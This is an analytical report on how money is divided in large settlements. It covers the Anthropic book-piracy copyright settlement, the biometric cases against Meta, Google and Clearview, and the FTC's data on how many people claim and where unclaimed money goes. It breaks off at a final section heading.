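The Textbook and Academic Authors Association (TAA), which represents about 4,000 writers, estimates that education authors make up roughly a quarter of the class. Authors as a group would receive roughly 37% of what Anthropic paid if a quarter of the works are education titles on which authors get a tenth, and authors and publishers share the rest equally. The authors' share of the settlement rises with every book an author owns outright and every successful challenge to a publisher's claim to 90%.

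The publishers' share is easier to see. Bloomsbury counted 14,087 of its titles on the list and expected to split the payments equally with its authors. At $3,063 per title, Bloomsbury's half would be about $21.6 million.

### Seven million files and 482,460 works

To get onto the list, a book needed an ISBN or an ASIN, the identification numbers that the book trade and Amazon use. Its owner also had to register it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Alsup set these conditions partly because registration lets owners seek statutory damages and means that courts presume the facts on the certificate are valid. The list has 482,460 works.

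That is about 7% of the seven million files. Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* confirms that class counsel built the list from those files. A pirate library may hold several copies or editions of one title, so seven million files does not mean seven million books. The Authors Guild lists duplicates, foreign editions, and missing or late registrations among the reasons for the gap, but does not say how many files each reason removed. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, a post from a blog that warns writers about bad deals, says that foreign and unregistered works made up the vast majority, but it starts from seven million "works" and so does not account for duplicates.

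Duplicates alone could explain the gap only if the average book appeared in more than 14 files. If it appeared in two, Anthropic would have pirated 3.5 million different books, and about one in seven would be on the list. If it appeared in five, Anthropic would have pirated 1.4 million, and about one in three would be on the list. Unless the average book appeared in more than seven files, most of the books that Anthropic pirated earned their owners nothing from the settlement.

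Those owners keep the right to sue, but for many it is worth little. An owner who registered too late generally cannot claim statutory damages and has to prove a loss, which for a single pirated copy may be the price of one book. Authors often relied on their publishers to register their books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes an author who lost the payment on three books because the publisher never registered them, and who had to give the same publisher half the money for the two it did register.

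The list also counts registrations rather than books. Courthouse News reported that at a May 2026 hearing, a class member told the judge about group registrations that each covered 40 separately published novels. The settlement treats each group as one work and pays $3,063 for it, or about $77 a novel. If the 40 novels had been registered separately, they would have brought in more than $122,000.

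Owners had claimed 93.2% of the works on the settlement's list by the final count, up from 91.3% in April 2026. In a typical class action, fewer than one in ten eligible people file a claim. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential owners, and the notices that were not returned as undeliverable covered 99.5% of the listed works.

The 93% rate is the share of works claimed, and a work counts as claimed if even one of its owners files. Publishers with long lists could file in bulk. An owner who doesn't reply, or whom the administrator can't reach, forfeits a share of the payment, according to the settlement's published answers, which Writer Beware reproduces. The proportion of eligible authors who receive money could therefore be well below 93%. If the average book appeared in two files, the claimed works are about 13% of the books Anthropic pirated.

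### Whether publishers have earned their half

Many authors regard the publishers' half as a windfall. They feel that piracy and AI hurt them most, and they see publishers collecting millions for books that authors wrote. Writers who replied to Writer Beware's post about Bloomsbury called the split "genuinely crap" and worse.

Publishers' legal argument for a share is that Anthropic infringed a right they own. Judge Alsup defined the class as the legal or beneficial owners of the exclusive right to reproduce each book. A publisher that holds that right is the legal owner, and an author who transferred it in return for royalties is the beneficial owner. According to Wolters Kluwer, Alsup chose this definition without anyone asking for it, which brought publishers and authors' estates into a case that three authors had started.

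More than 170 publishers also helped to find class members by giving the administrator contact details for their authors, as did the Authors Guild and the Science Fiction Writers of America. UC Press supplied details for all its affected authors, and the administrators then wrote to them directly, according to its *Anthropic Settlement FAQ*. Several authors who commented on Writer Beware had never heard from their publishers, but the notices came from the administrator, so this does not show that the publishers' lists were useless. A payment of $3,000 gives people a strong reason to claim, so the publishers' records can explain only part of the high claims rate.

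A publisher's share counts as capture if the copying did not hurt the publisher. The publisher of a book still on sale has a good case that it was hurt, because Anthropic could have bought a copy, and the publisher would have kept more of the price than the author. But that loss is only a few dollars, and the settlement pays about $3,000 a book, four times the statutory minimum, so the loss is a poor guide to dividing the money. An equal split that follows a common contract clause seems fair enough for these books.

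The case for capture is stronger where a book has been out of print for years. Its publisher was selling no copies and would have sold none to Anthropic, but it can still claim half if the author never asked for the rights back. Albanese's *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (2026) reports that the Authors Guild and other writers' groups have called on publishers to give up their claims on such books and to use some of their payouts for authors whom the registration rule excluded. Two authors commenting on Writer Beware said Amazon's publishing arm had already passed its rights to its authors. One of them attributed this to a conflict of interest, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

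The most bitter dispute has been over education titles. In October 2026 Kim Pawlak, the TAA's executive director, wrote to the court that many publishers were claiming 85% to 95% of the payments, in some cases on out-of-print books whose rights appeared to have reverted. Using the royalty rate to split the settlement money is questionable, because a royalty divides income from sales, out of which the publisher also pays for editing, printing and marketing, and settlement money carries none of those costs. But an author who assigned the whole copyright sold more than a trade author who licensed part of it, and may have expected nothing beyond the royalty.

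Pawlak's main complaint was about who can afford to argue over the split. Raising an education author's share from 10% to 50% would be worth about $1,225 on one book. At $550 an hour, the lowest rate that class counsel charged, that pays for a little over two hours of a lawyer's time. Publishers argue over thousands of books at once, so one percentage point of the split is worth about $430,000 to a publisher with as many titles as Bloomsbury, compared with $31 to the author of a single book. The $30 customer had the same problem, except that the authors already have class counsel, who represent the whole class, including the publishers on the other side of the argument.

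The settlement gives co-owners who disagree 60 days to settle the matter themselves, after which the administrator tries to mediate. If that fails, Theodore Cheng, a neutral court-appointed special master, decides, and nobody can appeal. The Authors Guild has offered to represent its members before Cheng, which gives some authors the kind of help that publishers already have. Two objectors argued that Cheng's appointment would favour publishers, but the judge rejected the argument after reviewing his credentials and a certification that he had no conflicts of interest.

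Some of the early disagreements were mistakes. Some publishers told the administrator that they had selected 100% when they meant to select the default, and the administrator corrected their claims. Some literary agents claimed 15%, although they own no rights in the books and would have to collect any commission from the author. Before the claims deadline, the academic publisher Sage agreed to send its authors a new email about the settlement, according to Publishers Weekly. The administrator promised to remind those who had already claimed that they could revise their percentages.

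### Objectors, opt-outs and lawyers without a fee

Class members and others filed 54 objections or comments, a tiny number for a class of this size, and Judge Martínez-Olguín overruled every objection. Many objectors thought $1.5 billion was too little because statutory damages can reach $150,000 a work, which would have come to more than $70 billion for the listed works. She replied that a jury might have awarded nothing, and that a verdict of many billions could have exceeded constitutional limits on damages. Anthropic had also asked the Ninth Circuit to undo the certification of the class, and the request was still pending when the parties settled. She compared the settlement with the statutory minimum of $750 a work and with the rejected Google Books settlement, which had offered at most about a tenth as much per book.

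Others, including several Italian publishers and authors with unregistered or group-registered books, wanted a longer list. The judge held that people outside the class have no standing to object, because the settlement leaves their claims untouched. The ruling is legally sound, but it meant that those with the most to gain from a longer list could not challenge it. Requests for a licensing scheme, credit in Claude's answers and the deletion of models also failed, because they went beyond what the case could deliver.

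The 350 valid opt-outs that arrived in time covered 1,802 works, or about 0.4% of the list. That is roughly one opt-out for every 1,450 potential class members whose notice got through, close to the rate of one in a thousand that Rothstein and Willging cite. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since sued Anthropic in joined cases, risking a smaller payment than the settlement offered for the chance of a larger one. The 1,802 works would have received about $5.5 million at the settlement rate, compared with $1.35 million at the statutory minimum and $270 million at the maximum, before lawyers' fees.

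The judge was strict about late requests. She accepted those from the novelist Laura Esquivel, who lives in Mexico, speaks Spanish and had suffered a stroke, and from her nephew and co-author Jordi Castells, who had never received a notice and applied a week late. She rejected a request to leave the settlement from Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills who had received at least one notice and asked more than four months after the deadline.

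Lawyers have been the most persistent challengers. Alsup had appointed only two firms as class counsel. He worried about how many others were attaching themselves to the case and refused to pay them from the fund. Martínez-Olguín kept to that decision and also declined to reimburse $340,000 that other firms had put towards expenses. In August 2026 Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, which publishers had brought in as "Publishers' Coordination Counsel", gave notice of appeal. They said they would concentrate on fees, but their notice covers the entire judgment, as Cader pointed out in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing* (2026). Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard appealed the next day over its own exclusion.

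Cowan DeBaets is not asking to change the total fees, so if it wins, its money should come out of class counsel's award and authors will lose nothing. If an appeal led to higher total fees, each extra $10 million would reduce payments by about $22 a work. One objector, Stacy Werner, also tried to appeal, but class counsel consider the attempt too late. Under the agreement, an appeal that concerns only fees does not delay payments to the class.

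### The first payments

Anthropic agreed to pay in four instalments and had paid three by late August 2026, totalling $1.05 billion, or 70% of the settlement before interest. The administrator told claimants on the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, to expect the first round in the week of 23 November, at about 70% of each award. This is consistent with class counsel's figure of $2,203.56 a work, or about $1,102 for an author on the default split. Faisal reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) that payments reached writers that week.

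The last $450 million should add about $933 a work, plus interest. Anthropic had to pay it by September 2027, or within 30 days of a qualifying funding event if that came sooner. Its stock-market listing in November started the 30-day period, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), a news item from a company that sells writing software. That would make the payment due in December 2026.

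Only works whose owners agreed on the split were eligible for the first round. Bloomsbury's receipts suggest that many of its titles were not. It received $9.3 million, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026), but half of the first payment on all 14,087 titles would have been about $15.5 million. The company has not explained the difference. Likely reasons include unresolved disputes, unclaimed titles and titles whose rights had reverted.

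During a dispute, the administrator holds the whole payment for that book, including any part both sides accept. If a publisher concedes 10% to a textbook author, the author cannot collect even that until the two agree on the rest or Cheng decides. A publisher with thousands of other titles can wait more easily than the author, which gives the author a reason to accept the publisher's figure.

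## Facial recognition: the same harm paid for through three routes

Facebook ran face-recognition software on its users' photographs for about ten years, and its parent company, Meta, has settled two large lawsuits accusing it of doing so without consent. A class action in Illinois won $650 million for the users. In Texas, the attorney general sued in the state's name, and Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion. Clearview AI, which sells a search engine for faces, faced a class action from people whose photographs it had taken from the web. Their lawyers negotiated a stake in the company for them, but an appeals court has since thrown out the deal.

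In the two Meta cases, different agents pursued the same company for the same conduct, which is close to the test that economic theory calls for but far from an experiment. Illinois lets residents sue over face scans, while Texas does not. Texas also has more than twice as many people, and it sued a year after a judge approved the Illinois settlement, so it knew what Meta would pay to avoid a trial. Any of these differences could explain why one settlement was larger. Clearview is a looser match because it scanned strangers rather than its own users and has far less money than Meta. The comparison is therefore good evidence of where the money went, but weak evidence of which route would have raised more in any one state.

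### Illinois: $650 million for the users

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to tell people and get their consent before collecting scans of their faces. Individuals can sue over a breach for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, or for their actual loss if that is greater. In 2015 Illinois users sued Facebook over Tag Suggestions, a feature that recognised faces in uploaded photographs so that users could label them with names. To do this, Facebook stored a template of each face.

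The parties first settled for $550 million, but James Donato, the federal judge in the case, refused to approve the deal. He was concerned about the discount on statutory damages and doubted that Facebook would have to make meaningful changes. Facebook then added $100 million and agreed to turn off face recognition for every user who had not opted in. One of its managers testified that this change would apply worldwide. Facebook also agreed to delete class members' face templates unless they gave fresh consent.

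In the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), Judge Donato recorded that 1,571,608 people filed claims on time. That is about 22% of the 6.9 million class members suggested by Facebook's data, or 17% of the 9.4 million potential members on the notice list. Donato put the typical claims rate in consumer class actions at 4% to 9%.

Facebook's ability to contact its own users probably explains much of the difference. It put notices in their feeds and notifications, which 9.1 million people saw. Few defendants can do this. Clearview, for example, has no accounts with the people it scans. Counsel also helped. When they found that Gmail had sent about 5.7 million emails to spam folders, they got Google to fix it. On the advice of the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, they had the claims website require anyone who tried to leave without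 filing to click a button acknowledging that other people would get their share.

Three law firms, including Edelson, which later sought a fee in the Anthropic settlement, had worked 30,104 hours on the case. They asked for $110 million, or 16.9% of the fund, and Donato awarded $97.5 million, or 15%. That came to about $3,240 an hour, 4.71 times their normal rates. Starting from the usual 25% on a fund this large, he wrote, would be "the equivalent of a Willy Wonka golden ticket". Cutting the fee request gave each claimant about $8 more, much less than the roughly $54 each gained, after the lawyers' 15%, from his refusal of the first settlement.

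Expenses, administration and awards of $5,000 to each of the three named plaintiffs took another $2.8 million. That left $549.7 million, a money share of 85%, or about $350 per claimant. Donato put the payment at "at least $345". Administration cost $1.16 per claim, against $33 per claimed work in the Anthropic settlement, where the administrator also has to divide payments between co-owners.

None of the fund went back to Facebook, so the people who claimed also split the shares of those who didn't. If all 6.9 million had claimed, each would have received about $80. The 5.3 million who neither claimed nor opted out received no money and lost their claims over the templates. Only 109 people opted out.

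A law firm with no role in the case posted an online notice inviting people to "sign up for a claim", when it was trying to recruit people who would opt out. About 3,700 class members responded before Donato held a hearing. The firm then took the notice down and agreed to send a correction.

A payment of $350 is roughly a third of the minimum award for a user who won at trial. Objectors compared the fund with the billions of dollars in full statutory damages. Donato replied that the users might well have lost. Facebook denied that its software scanned "face geometry" as the law defines it, and argued that the law might not reach servers outside Illinois. Donato also doubted that an award of several billion dollars would survive a constitutional challenge, much as Judge Martínez-Olguín did in the Anthropic books case.

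### Texas: penalties for the state

Texas has had a similar consent rule since 2009, in a statute known as CUBI, but the remedy is different. A company that breaks the rule can owe a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, according to *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent*, a client note from the law firm Vinson & Elkins. A lawyer told Biometric Update, a trade publication, that these penalties are the only remedy. A Texan whose face Facebook scanned therefore had nothing to claim under the statute.

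Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta in February 2022 and settled in July 2024. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Meta would pay $500 million within about a month and $225 million a year from 2025 to 2028. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

The Texas Attorney General's office announced that Meta would pay "the state of Texas" and mentioned no payment to residents. It did not say whether the money would go into the general budget, but state finance documents suggest that it did. In the *Biennial Revenue Estimate*, Hegar (2025), the comptroller and the state's chief financial officer, expected Texas to collect $1.307 billion in "Settlements of Claims" for general spending over budget years 2026 and 2027. Payments from an old tobacco settlement account for $830 million of that. The remaining $477 million is slightly more than the $450 million Meta owes in two instalments over the same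 period. The summary table does not name the companies, so the match is not conclusive. A 2025 budget amendment published by the Texas Legislature also suggests that the money went into the general budget, because it proposed paying outside lawyers from recovered money after its deposit in the state treasury.

If that is where the money went, no resident received a cheque, and all 31 million Texans benefited slightly, including those who never appeared in a Facebook photograph. The $450 million is about 0.2% of what the state had available for general spending in those two years. After the lawyers' bills, the whole settlement comes to about $41 per Texan over five years.

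In a settlement announced in May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion. The settlement ended two lawsuits, one over location tracking and the other over facial data and voiceprints, so it is unclear how much of the money is for facial data.

This is hard to call intermediary capture, because Texans would have received nothing without the state's lawsuits and the state did not take over a claim that belonged to them. But the legislature wrote the 2009 statute that left residents without a claim, and Illinois shows that a law with individual claims can work. Anyone who thinks the people scanned should have been paid has a stronger complaint against that statute than against the settlements.

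### How Texas paid its lawyers

Paxton's office has more than 700 lawyers, but it hired private firms for both cases. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton is handing more of his office’s work*, an investigation published with ProPublica, reports that a firm receives the lesser of a percentage of the settlement and four times the value of its billed hours if it wins, and nothing if it loses.

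Keller Postman's 11% share of the Meta settlement would have been $154 million, but the amount based on its hours was lower, so the firm charged that instead. According to Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024), it charged $93.36 million in fees for about 28,000 hours, plus $3.29 million in expenses. McKool Smith worked half as many hours and charged $42.6 million. The fees total $136 million, or 9.7% of the settlement, and the Tribune put the total paid to the two firms at $143 million. Together, the firms charged about $3,240 an hour, almost exactly what Donato awarded the Facebook lawyers in Illinois.

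When hours determine the fee, this formula has the weakness that Coffee saw in hourly pay, and each extra hour earns the firm four times its normal rate. Keller Postman could have billed over 50% more hours before its fee reached the 11% limit. Nothing suggests that it padded its bill, and the limit protects the state from paying a windfall. But the contract paid the firm for time rather than for the result, which is odd for a fee that depends on winning.

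The Tribune's most striking example is Zina Bash, who led the Meta case for Keller Postman after leaving a senior post in Paxton's office. Six and a half hours of her work on one day in May 2024 cost the state $24,570. At her old salary, they would have cost $641. The comparison overstates the waste, because the firm would have earned nothing if Texas had lost, and a salary leaves out the cost of running an office. But the state chose to pay for protection against owing fees if it lost, and a government with 700 lawyers and a large budget needs that protection less than a customer with a $30 claim does.

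Norton Rose Fulbright billed $156.5 million for the Google cases, or 11.4% of the settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026) attributes $77.3 million of that to the biometric suit. Before the bill arrived, the Tribune had calculated that the firm's contracts might allow it to charge more than $350 million.

These percentages are lower than the 15% in Illinois, but they are harder to check because the attorney general picks the firms without competitive bids and state legislators cannot challenge the choice. The Tribune found that Norton Rose Fulbright and its lawyers had given $39,500 to Paxton's campaigns since he took office. Florida puts most such contracts out to bid and caps the fee at $50 million. Paxton argues that companies of this size would overwhelm most legal teams, and his office says Texas could not have had a better return.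 Bids would have shown whether another capable firm would have taken the cases for less.

### Larger sums and conduct terms

Meta paid $1.4 billion to settle with Texas and $650 million to settle the private lawsuit in Illinois. Illinois has nearly 13 million people, so its settlement came to about $50 per resident, compared with $45 in Texas. Adjusted for population, the two cases don't support the argument, made by supporters of public enforcement, that a state can win more than private lawyers can.

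Google is a better example for supporters of state suits. It settled an Illinois class action over biometric data for $100 million in 2022, or about $8 per resident, and paid Texas about $44 per resident. Even if only half of the Texas money was for face data, Texas got nearly three times as much per resident. The threat of $25,000 per violation may have helped, as may the simpler procedure, since a state doesn't need to certify a class. The strongest argument for the Texas suits is that without them, Meta and Google would have paid little or nothing for collecting Texans' biometric data.

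A state can also demand changes in conduct. The judgment bars Meta from breaking the Texas biometric law, which it already had to obey. A more useful term requires Meta to tell the attorney general about current or planned activities that the law might cover. If Texas objects, the two sides have 60 days to try to resolve the dispute. The notice requirement could affect future products, but it did not affect Tag Suggestions, because Facebook had closed that system in 2021, before Texas sued, and said it had deleted the facial data of more than a billion people.

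Google's spokesman said the Texas settlement would put no new restrictions on the company. Forty other states settled with Google over location tracking in 2022 for $392 million, less than a third of what Texas later won. The 2022 deal required new privacy disclosures and an annual compliance report, and limited what Google could share with advertisers. Doug Peterson, Nebraska's attorney general at the time, told the Tribune that stopping the bad behaviour mattered more than the money.

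Darren McCarty, who once ran civil litigation for Paxton and later reported him to the FBI, thinks private lawyers have a reason to focus on money because it determines their pay. The two Google settlements fit this view but don't prove it, since Google may have had less left to change after the 2022 deal. Texas has kept using the route. In August 2026, Paxton reached another settlement with Meta worth more than $1 billion, this time over child safety (Klibanoff, 2026).

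### Clearview: payment in shares of the company

Clearview collected more than three billion photographs from social media and other websites, according to the complaint summarised in Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*. Its software turns each face into a set of measurements. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from, which can reveal the person's name, friends, politics or religion. Lawsuits followed soon after the *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, and the federal courts combined eleven of them in Illinois.

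The class was everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Illinois residents had claims under the state's biometric law, which provides awards of $1,000 and $5,000. Residents of California, New York and Virginia had less direct claims, such as for the commercial use of a person's identity. Everyone else had only a claim for unjust enrichment, the principle that a company should give up what it gained unfairly.

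*In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion from the Seventh Circuit, explains how the parties settled on shares. A first round of talks failed because the plaintiffs wanted a large cash payment that Clearview could not afford. The mediator, retired judge Wayne Andersen, stated that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. A win at trial could have bankrupted Clearview and left the class competing with other creditors for a small fraction of what it was owed.

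In 2023 Clearview and the class agreed that the class would receive the value of 23% of the company. The class would be paid if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. If Clearview issued shares to new investors first, the 23% would shrink in proportion to the founders' holdings. At a January 2024 valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth $51.75 million.

Those events might never happen, so the settlement let Sidney Schenkier, the retired magistrate judge it appointed to act for the class, sell the stake to a third party at a reasonable price. Alternatively, until 30 September 2027, he could demand cash equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue since the court's final approval. The trial judge approved the deal on 20 March 2025, so a claim at the deadline would cover about two and a half years of revenue. To match the headline figure of $51.75 million, Clearview would have had to take in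 about $120 million a year, which seems a lot for a company valued at $225 million. The cash option was therefore probably worth much less, and the trial judge had approved the settlement without examining Clearview's revenue.

The class would divide any money it received by shares, with ten for each Illinois resident, five for each resident of California, New York or Virginia, and one for anyone else. Suppose that 100,000 people claimed from Illinois, 200,000 from the other three states and 500,000 from the rest of the country, for a total of 2.5 million shares. Ignoring fees, the stake would pay $207 to each Illinois claimant, $103.50 to each claimant from the other three states and $20.70 to everyone else, who would make up most of the claimants but receive a fifth of the money.

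Two class members, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, objected through lawyers at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and a coalition of state attorneys general also opposed the deal. They mainly complained that people who had sued over an invasion of privacy would now profit from its growth. The court accepted equity in principle, reasoning that a risky stake in a weak company could be fair compensation for uncertain claims. Hamilton wrote that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's present business clearly violates, and left the wider question to legislators. He also saw a practical advantage in the lawyers being paid only when the class was.

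That answer deals better with the legal point than with what class members want. Someone whose only complaint is that she is in the database gains nothing she wants from a small stake in the company. A class member who wants money does better with shares than as a creditor of a bankrupt company. Hamilton mentioned a proposal that might suit both, a market in which class members could sell their settlement shares to one another.

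### Why the appeals court rejected the deal

None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the settlement. By then an attorney had left lead counsel's firm and taken them with him as clients. Lead counsel replaced them with four new representatives, and the settlement went ahead.

Lead counsel, whose deal the eight representatives had refused, implied that the refusals came from disagreements with the representatives' new lawyers about strategy. By lead counsel's account, some of those lawyers wanted only a court order, with the available cash going to legal fees, while others would have gone after Clearview's customers or litigated until the company was bankrupt. The first plan would have given the class no money, so the eight were not obviously better at protecting its financial interests. But a court order or a bankruptcy would have done more to stop Clearview than the settlement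 did.

On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval for a narrower reason. Every representative who supported the deal came from Illinois, California, New York or Virginia, so each would collect five or ten shares. No representative or lawyer acted only for the people who would get one share. The total payout was fixed, so each extra share for one group reduced what the others received. In the invented example, giving the 500,000 two shares each would have raised their payment to $34.50 and cut an Illinois claimant's from $207 to $172.50.

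The court thought that Illinois residents probably had the strongest claims and people outside the four states the weakest. But the ratio of ten to five to one might have been right or badly wrong, and nobody could tell because the people due the smallest share had taken no part in the bargaining. The remedy is to give them their own representative and lawyer. Making sure the division is fair therefore means paying another intermediary.

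Hamilton drew on a 2011 ruling about a copyright settlement that paid less for one category of works. The representatives owned works in every category, so they cared about their total payment and had no reason to defend the weakest claims. The Anthropic settlement did not raise that problem because its class excluded unregistered books.

Hamilton wrote that replacing all eight representatives was a possible "red flag", and he told the trial court to consider whether the new representatives had protected the class or the lawyers' interest in settling. The class has received nothing so far, and if the parties return with a similar deal, the trial court must also look at Clearview's revenue and estimate what the cash option is worth.

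### The ACLU settlement and the three routes compared

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued Clearview separately in an Illinois state court and settled in May 2022. The settlement bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois biometric law, and it required Clearview to let Illinois residents opt out. Clearview's earlier customers had included private companies that wanted to identify people on surveillance cameras, but it now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. It has since extended the opt-out to states such as California and Virginia, where new laws required it.

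The ban on private access protects people in every state, including the class members who would have had a single share. Police can still search for them, and most cannot remove their faces from Clearview's database. The ACLU's success also left the class with less to ask a court to stop, because Clearview had already given up its private customers. Hamilton cited this in accepting a deal that provided only money.

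| Case | Total paid | Lawyers' fees | Money share | Coverage | Change of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook class action, Illinois | $650m | $97.5m (15%) | 85% | 22% | Face recognition off unless users opt in; templates deleted without consent |
| Texas v. Meta | $1.4bn over five years | $136m (9.7%) | 0%; the rest goes to the state | 0% | Meta must tell the state about biometric activities; it had already closed the system |
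| Texas v. Google | $1.375bn, including location tracking | $156.5m (11.4%) | 0%; no payments to residents announced | 0% | None, according to Google |
| Clearview class action | Nothing so far; stake once worth $51.75m | Nothing so far | None yet | None yet | None; the separate ACLU settlement ended private access |

If the state's budget counts as a payment to its residents, Texas has a money share of about 90% and coverage of 100%, better than Illinois on both measures. But all Texans get the same, whether or not a company scanned their face, and they can't tell what they received. In Illinois, only people with a claim could collect the payment, and more than three-quarters of them never did.

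The change in Facebook's default settings may have been worth more to the class as a whole than the money, since it also applied to the 5.3 million people who did not file and to users outside Illinois. Facebook closed the whole system later in 2021, after the class settlement and before Texas sued, so the Texas payment cannot have caused the closure. The Illinois payment is one possible cause among others.

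The Illinois route may pay less from now on because a 2024 amendment to the state's law treats repeated scans of one person as a single violation. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court has applied the amendment to older cases and that experts expect settlements to shrink. Lawyers are still bringing such cases, and in October 2026 a federal judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial over face scans in its Photos app (Holland, 2026, *Apple can’t escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*).

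## How many people claim, and what happens to unclaimed money

More than a fifth of eligible Facebook users in Illinois filed claims, and owners claimed over 90% of the listed works in the Anthropic settlement. Both rates are unusually high. In a typical consumer settlement, about 90% of eligible people never file a claim, so the rules for unclaimed money can matter more than the lawyers' fee.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

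The best evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019). The FTC ordered seven large settlement administrators to each hand over data on their ten biggest consumer settlements, by number of notices, in each year from 2013 to 2015. The 149 usable cases concerned matters such as overdraft charges, debt collection and privacy. The median claims rate was 9%. The average weighted by the number of people notified was lower, at 4%, because the biggest settlements tended to have the lowest rates.

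| Main form of notice | Weighted average claims rate | Median claims rate |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or packet by post | 10% | 16% |
| Postcard | 6% | 7% |
| Email | 3% | 2% |
| All cases | 4% | 9% |

Postcards with a detachable claim form did about twice as well as those without one. In ten cases with data, only 14% of people opened the emails. The FTC also showed sample emails to volunteers in an online survey, and fewer than half understood that the message was about a settlement or refund rather than an advertisement.

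This does not prove that switching from email to paper would triple the claims rate, because a company that has its customers' postal addresses may also have a closer relationship with them. The FTC makes the same point about its own data.

The claims rate varied little with the size of the payment, averaging 6% where the median payment was under $10 and 7% where it was over $200. One likely reason is that about a third of the notices gave no estimate of the payment, and many people never read the notice. The Anthropic settlement offered about $3,000 a work, far more than most of these cases, so its high claims rate doesn't contradict the finding.

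On average, administrators approved 86% of claims, and people cashed 77% of the cheques sent. Multiplying these rates by the average claim rate suggests that fewer than 3% of the people notified received money. This estimate is rough because the three averages cover slightly different cases.

### Newer figures and missing ones

Nobody seems to have repeated the FTC's study. *Why People Don't Claim Class Action Settlement Money* (Nathanson, 2026), an article from a law firm that represents plaintiffs, still relies on the FTC's 9% median. *Approved Claims Rates in Securities Class Actions* (Yavorsky, 2026) covers more than 350 settlements with investors and finds no clear trend in claims rates between 2015 and 2024. This suggests that online filing did not make claiming much easier for investors, but they are a weak guide to consumers because they have brokers and often large sums at stake.

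Jones Day (2020), a law firm that defends companies, found that class members received an average of 23% of the money in consumer fraud settlements that required a claim. The rest went to fees, expenses and charities. In the Facebook case, class members received 85%. Jones Day's clients benefit from the view that class actions mainly enrich lawyers, but the FTC's claims rates make a low figure believable wherever a settlement doesn't divide unclaimed money among claimants.

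The evidence has a selection problem, because settlements rarely come with public figures on who was paid. *Class Action Study*, from the Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby, had distribution data for only six cases. The FTC used its legal powers to get data that wasn't public, but it asked for the largest settlements, and some administrators couldn't retrieve old files. It also measured claims as a share of the people notified, which leaves out people the company harmed but couldn't identify. True coverage is therefore lower than the measured rate in cases where the company kept poor records.

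### Four destinations for unclaimed money

Suppose a settlement has $50 million left after fees and costs, and a million people are entitled to $50 each. If 9% of them claim, they collect $4.5 million and $45.5 million goes unclaimed. Under the settlement, the unclaimed money can go back to the defendant, to the people who claimed, to a charity or to the state.

If unclaimed money goes back to the defendant, the defendant saves $50 every time somebody gives up on a long form or can't find an old receipt. Class counsel have little reason to object if the judge calculates their fee on the full fund. A judge can change that by basing the fee on what people claim, as Congress required in 2005 for settlements that pay in coupons.

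Sharing the money among claimants gives each about $556. The defendant pays the same however many people claim, so it no longer benefits from making the claim form difficult. Each claimant gets more when fewer people claim, and a payment that large attracts people the company never harmed. Administrators respond by asking for proof, which also discourages honest claimants. Capping each payment makes fraud less attractive but can leave money that has to go elsewhere.

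Paying a charity also costs the defendant the full amount, unless it chooses one it would have supported anyway. Class counsel may favour their own causes or universities. They also have less reason to search for class members if they earn the same percentage from one cheque to a charity as from a million small payments.

Neither negotiating party gains if the state gets the money, which may be why the other three options are more familiar. The effect on the class depends on what the state does. An unclaimed-property office can hold each person's share in their name until they ask for it, so coverage can keep rising for years. A state can also add the money to its general budget, as Texas appears to have done with Meta's settlement payment.

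### Google's charity-only settlements

*Frank v. Gaos*, the case in which 129 million Google users were to receive nothing, began with a complaint that Google had passed people's search terms to the websites they clicked on. Theodore Frank, a lawyer who specialises in objecting to class settlements, argued that the money should go to class members who filed claims. He also objected that some of the recipients were universities where class counsel had studied.

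After the lawyers' fee, administration and other costs, about $5.3 million was left for the charities, or four cents for each class member. If people had claimed at the FTC's average rate of 4%, about 5.2 million would have shared the money, receiving about $1.03 each. Processing a claim in the Facebook case cost $1.16. At that cost, processing the claims would have taken more than the $5.3 million available, so giving the money to charities was defensible.

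The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2019 because it was unclear whether the users had suffered the concrete harm that federal courts require. The parties later settled again, for $23 million instead of $8.5 million, with cash for people who filed claims. Lawyers expected payments of nearly $8 each. Whether it is practical to pay class members therefore depends partly on how much their lawyers obtain. A judge who accepts that a fund is too small to distribute should also ask why it is so small.

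The practice continued in May 2024, when a federal judge in California approved a $62 million settlement over Google's storage of people's locations. The money left after fees went to nonprofit organisations. The *Order Granting Final Settlement Approval* records one written objection, on behalf of three people. Before fees, an equal division among the nearly 250 million class members would have given each about 25 cents, but if 4% had claimed, each claimant would have received more than $6.

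### Siri and Google Assistant

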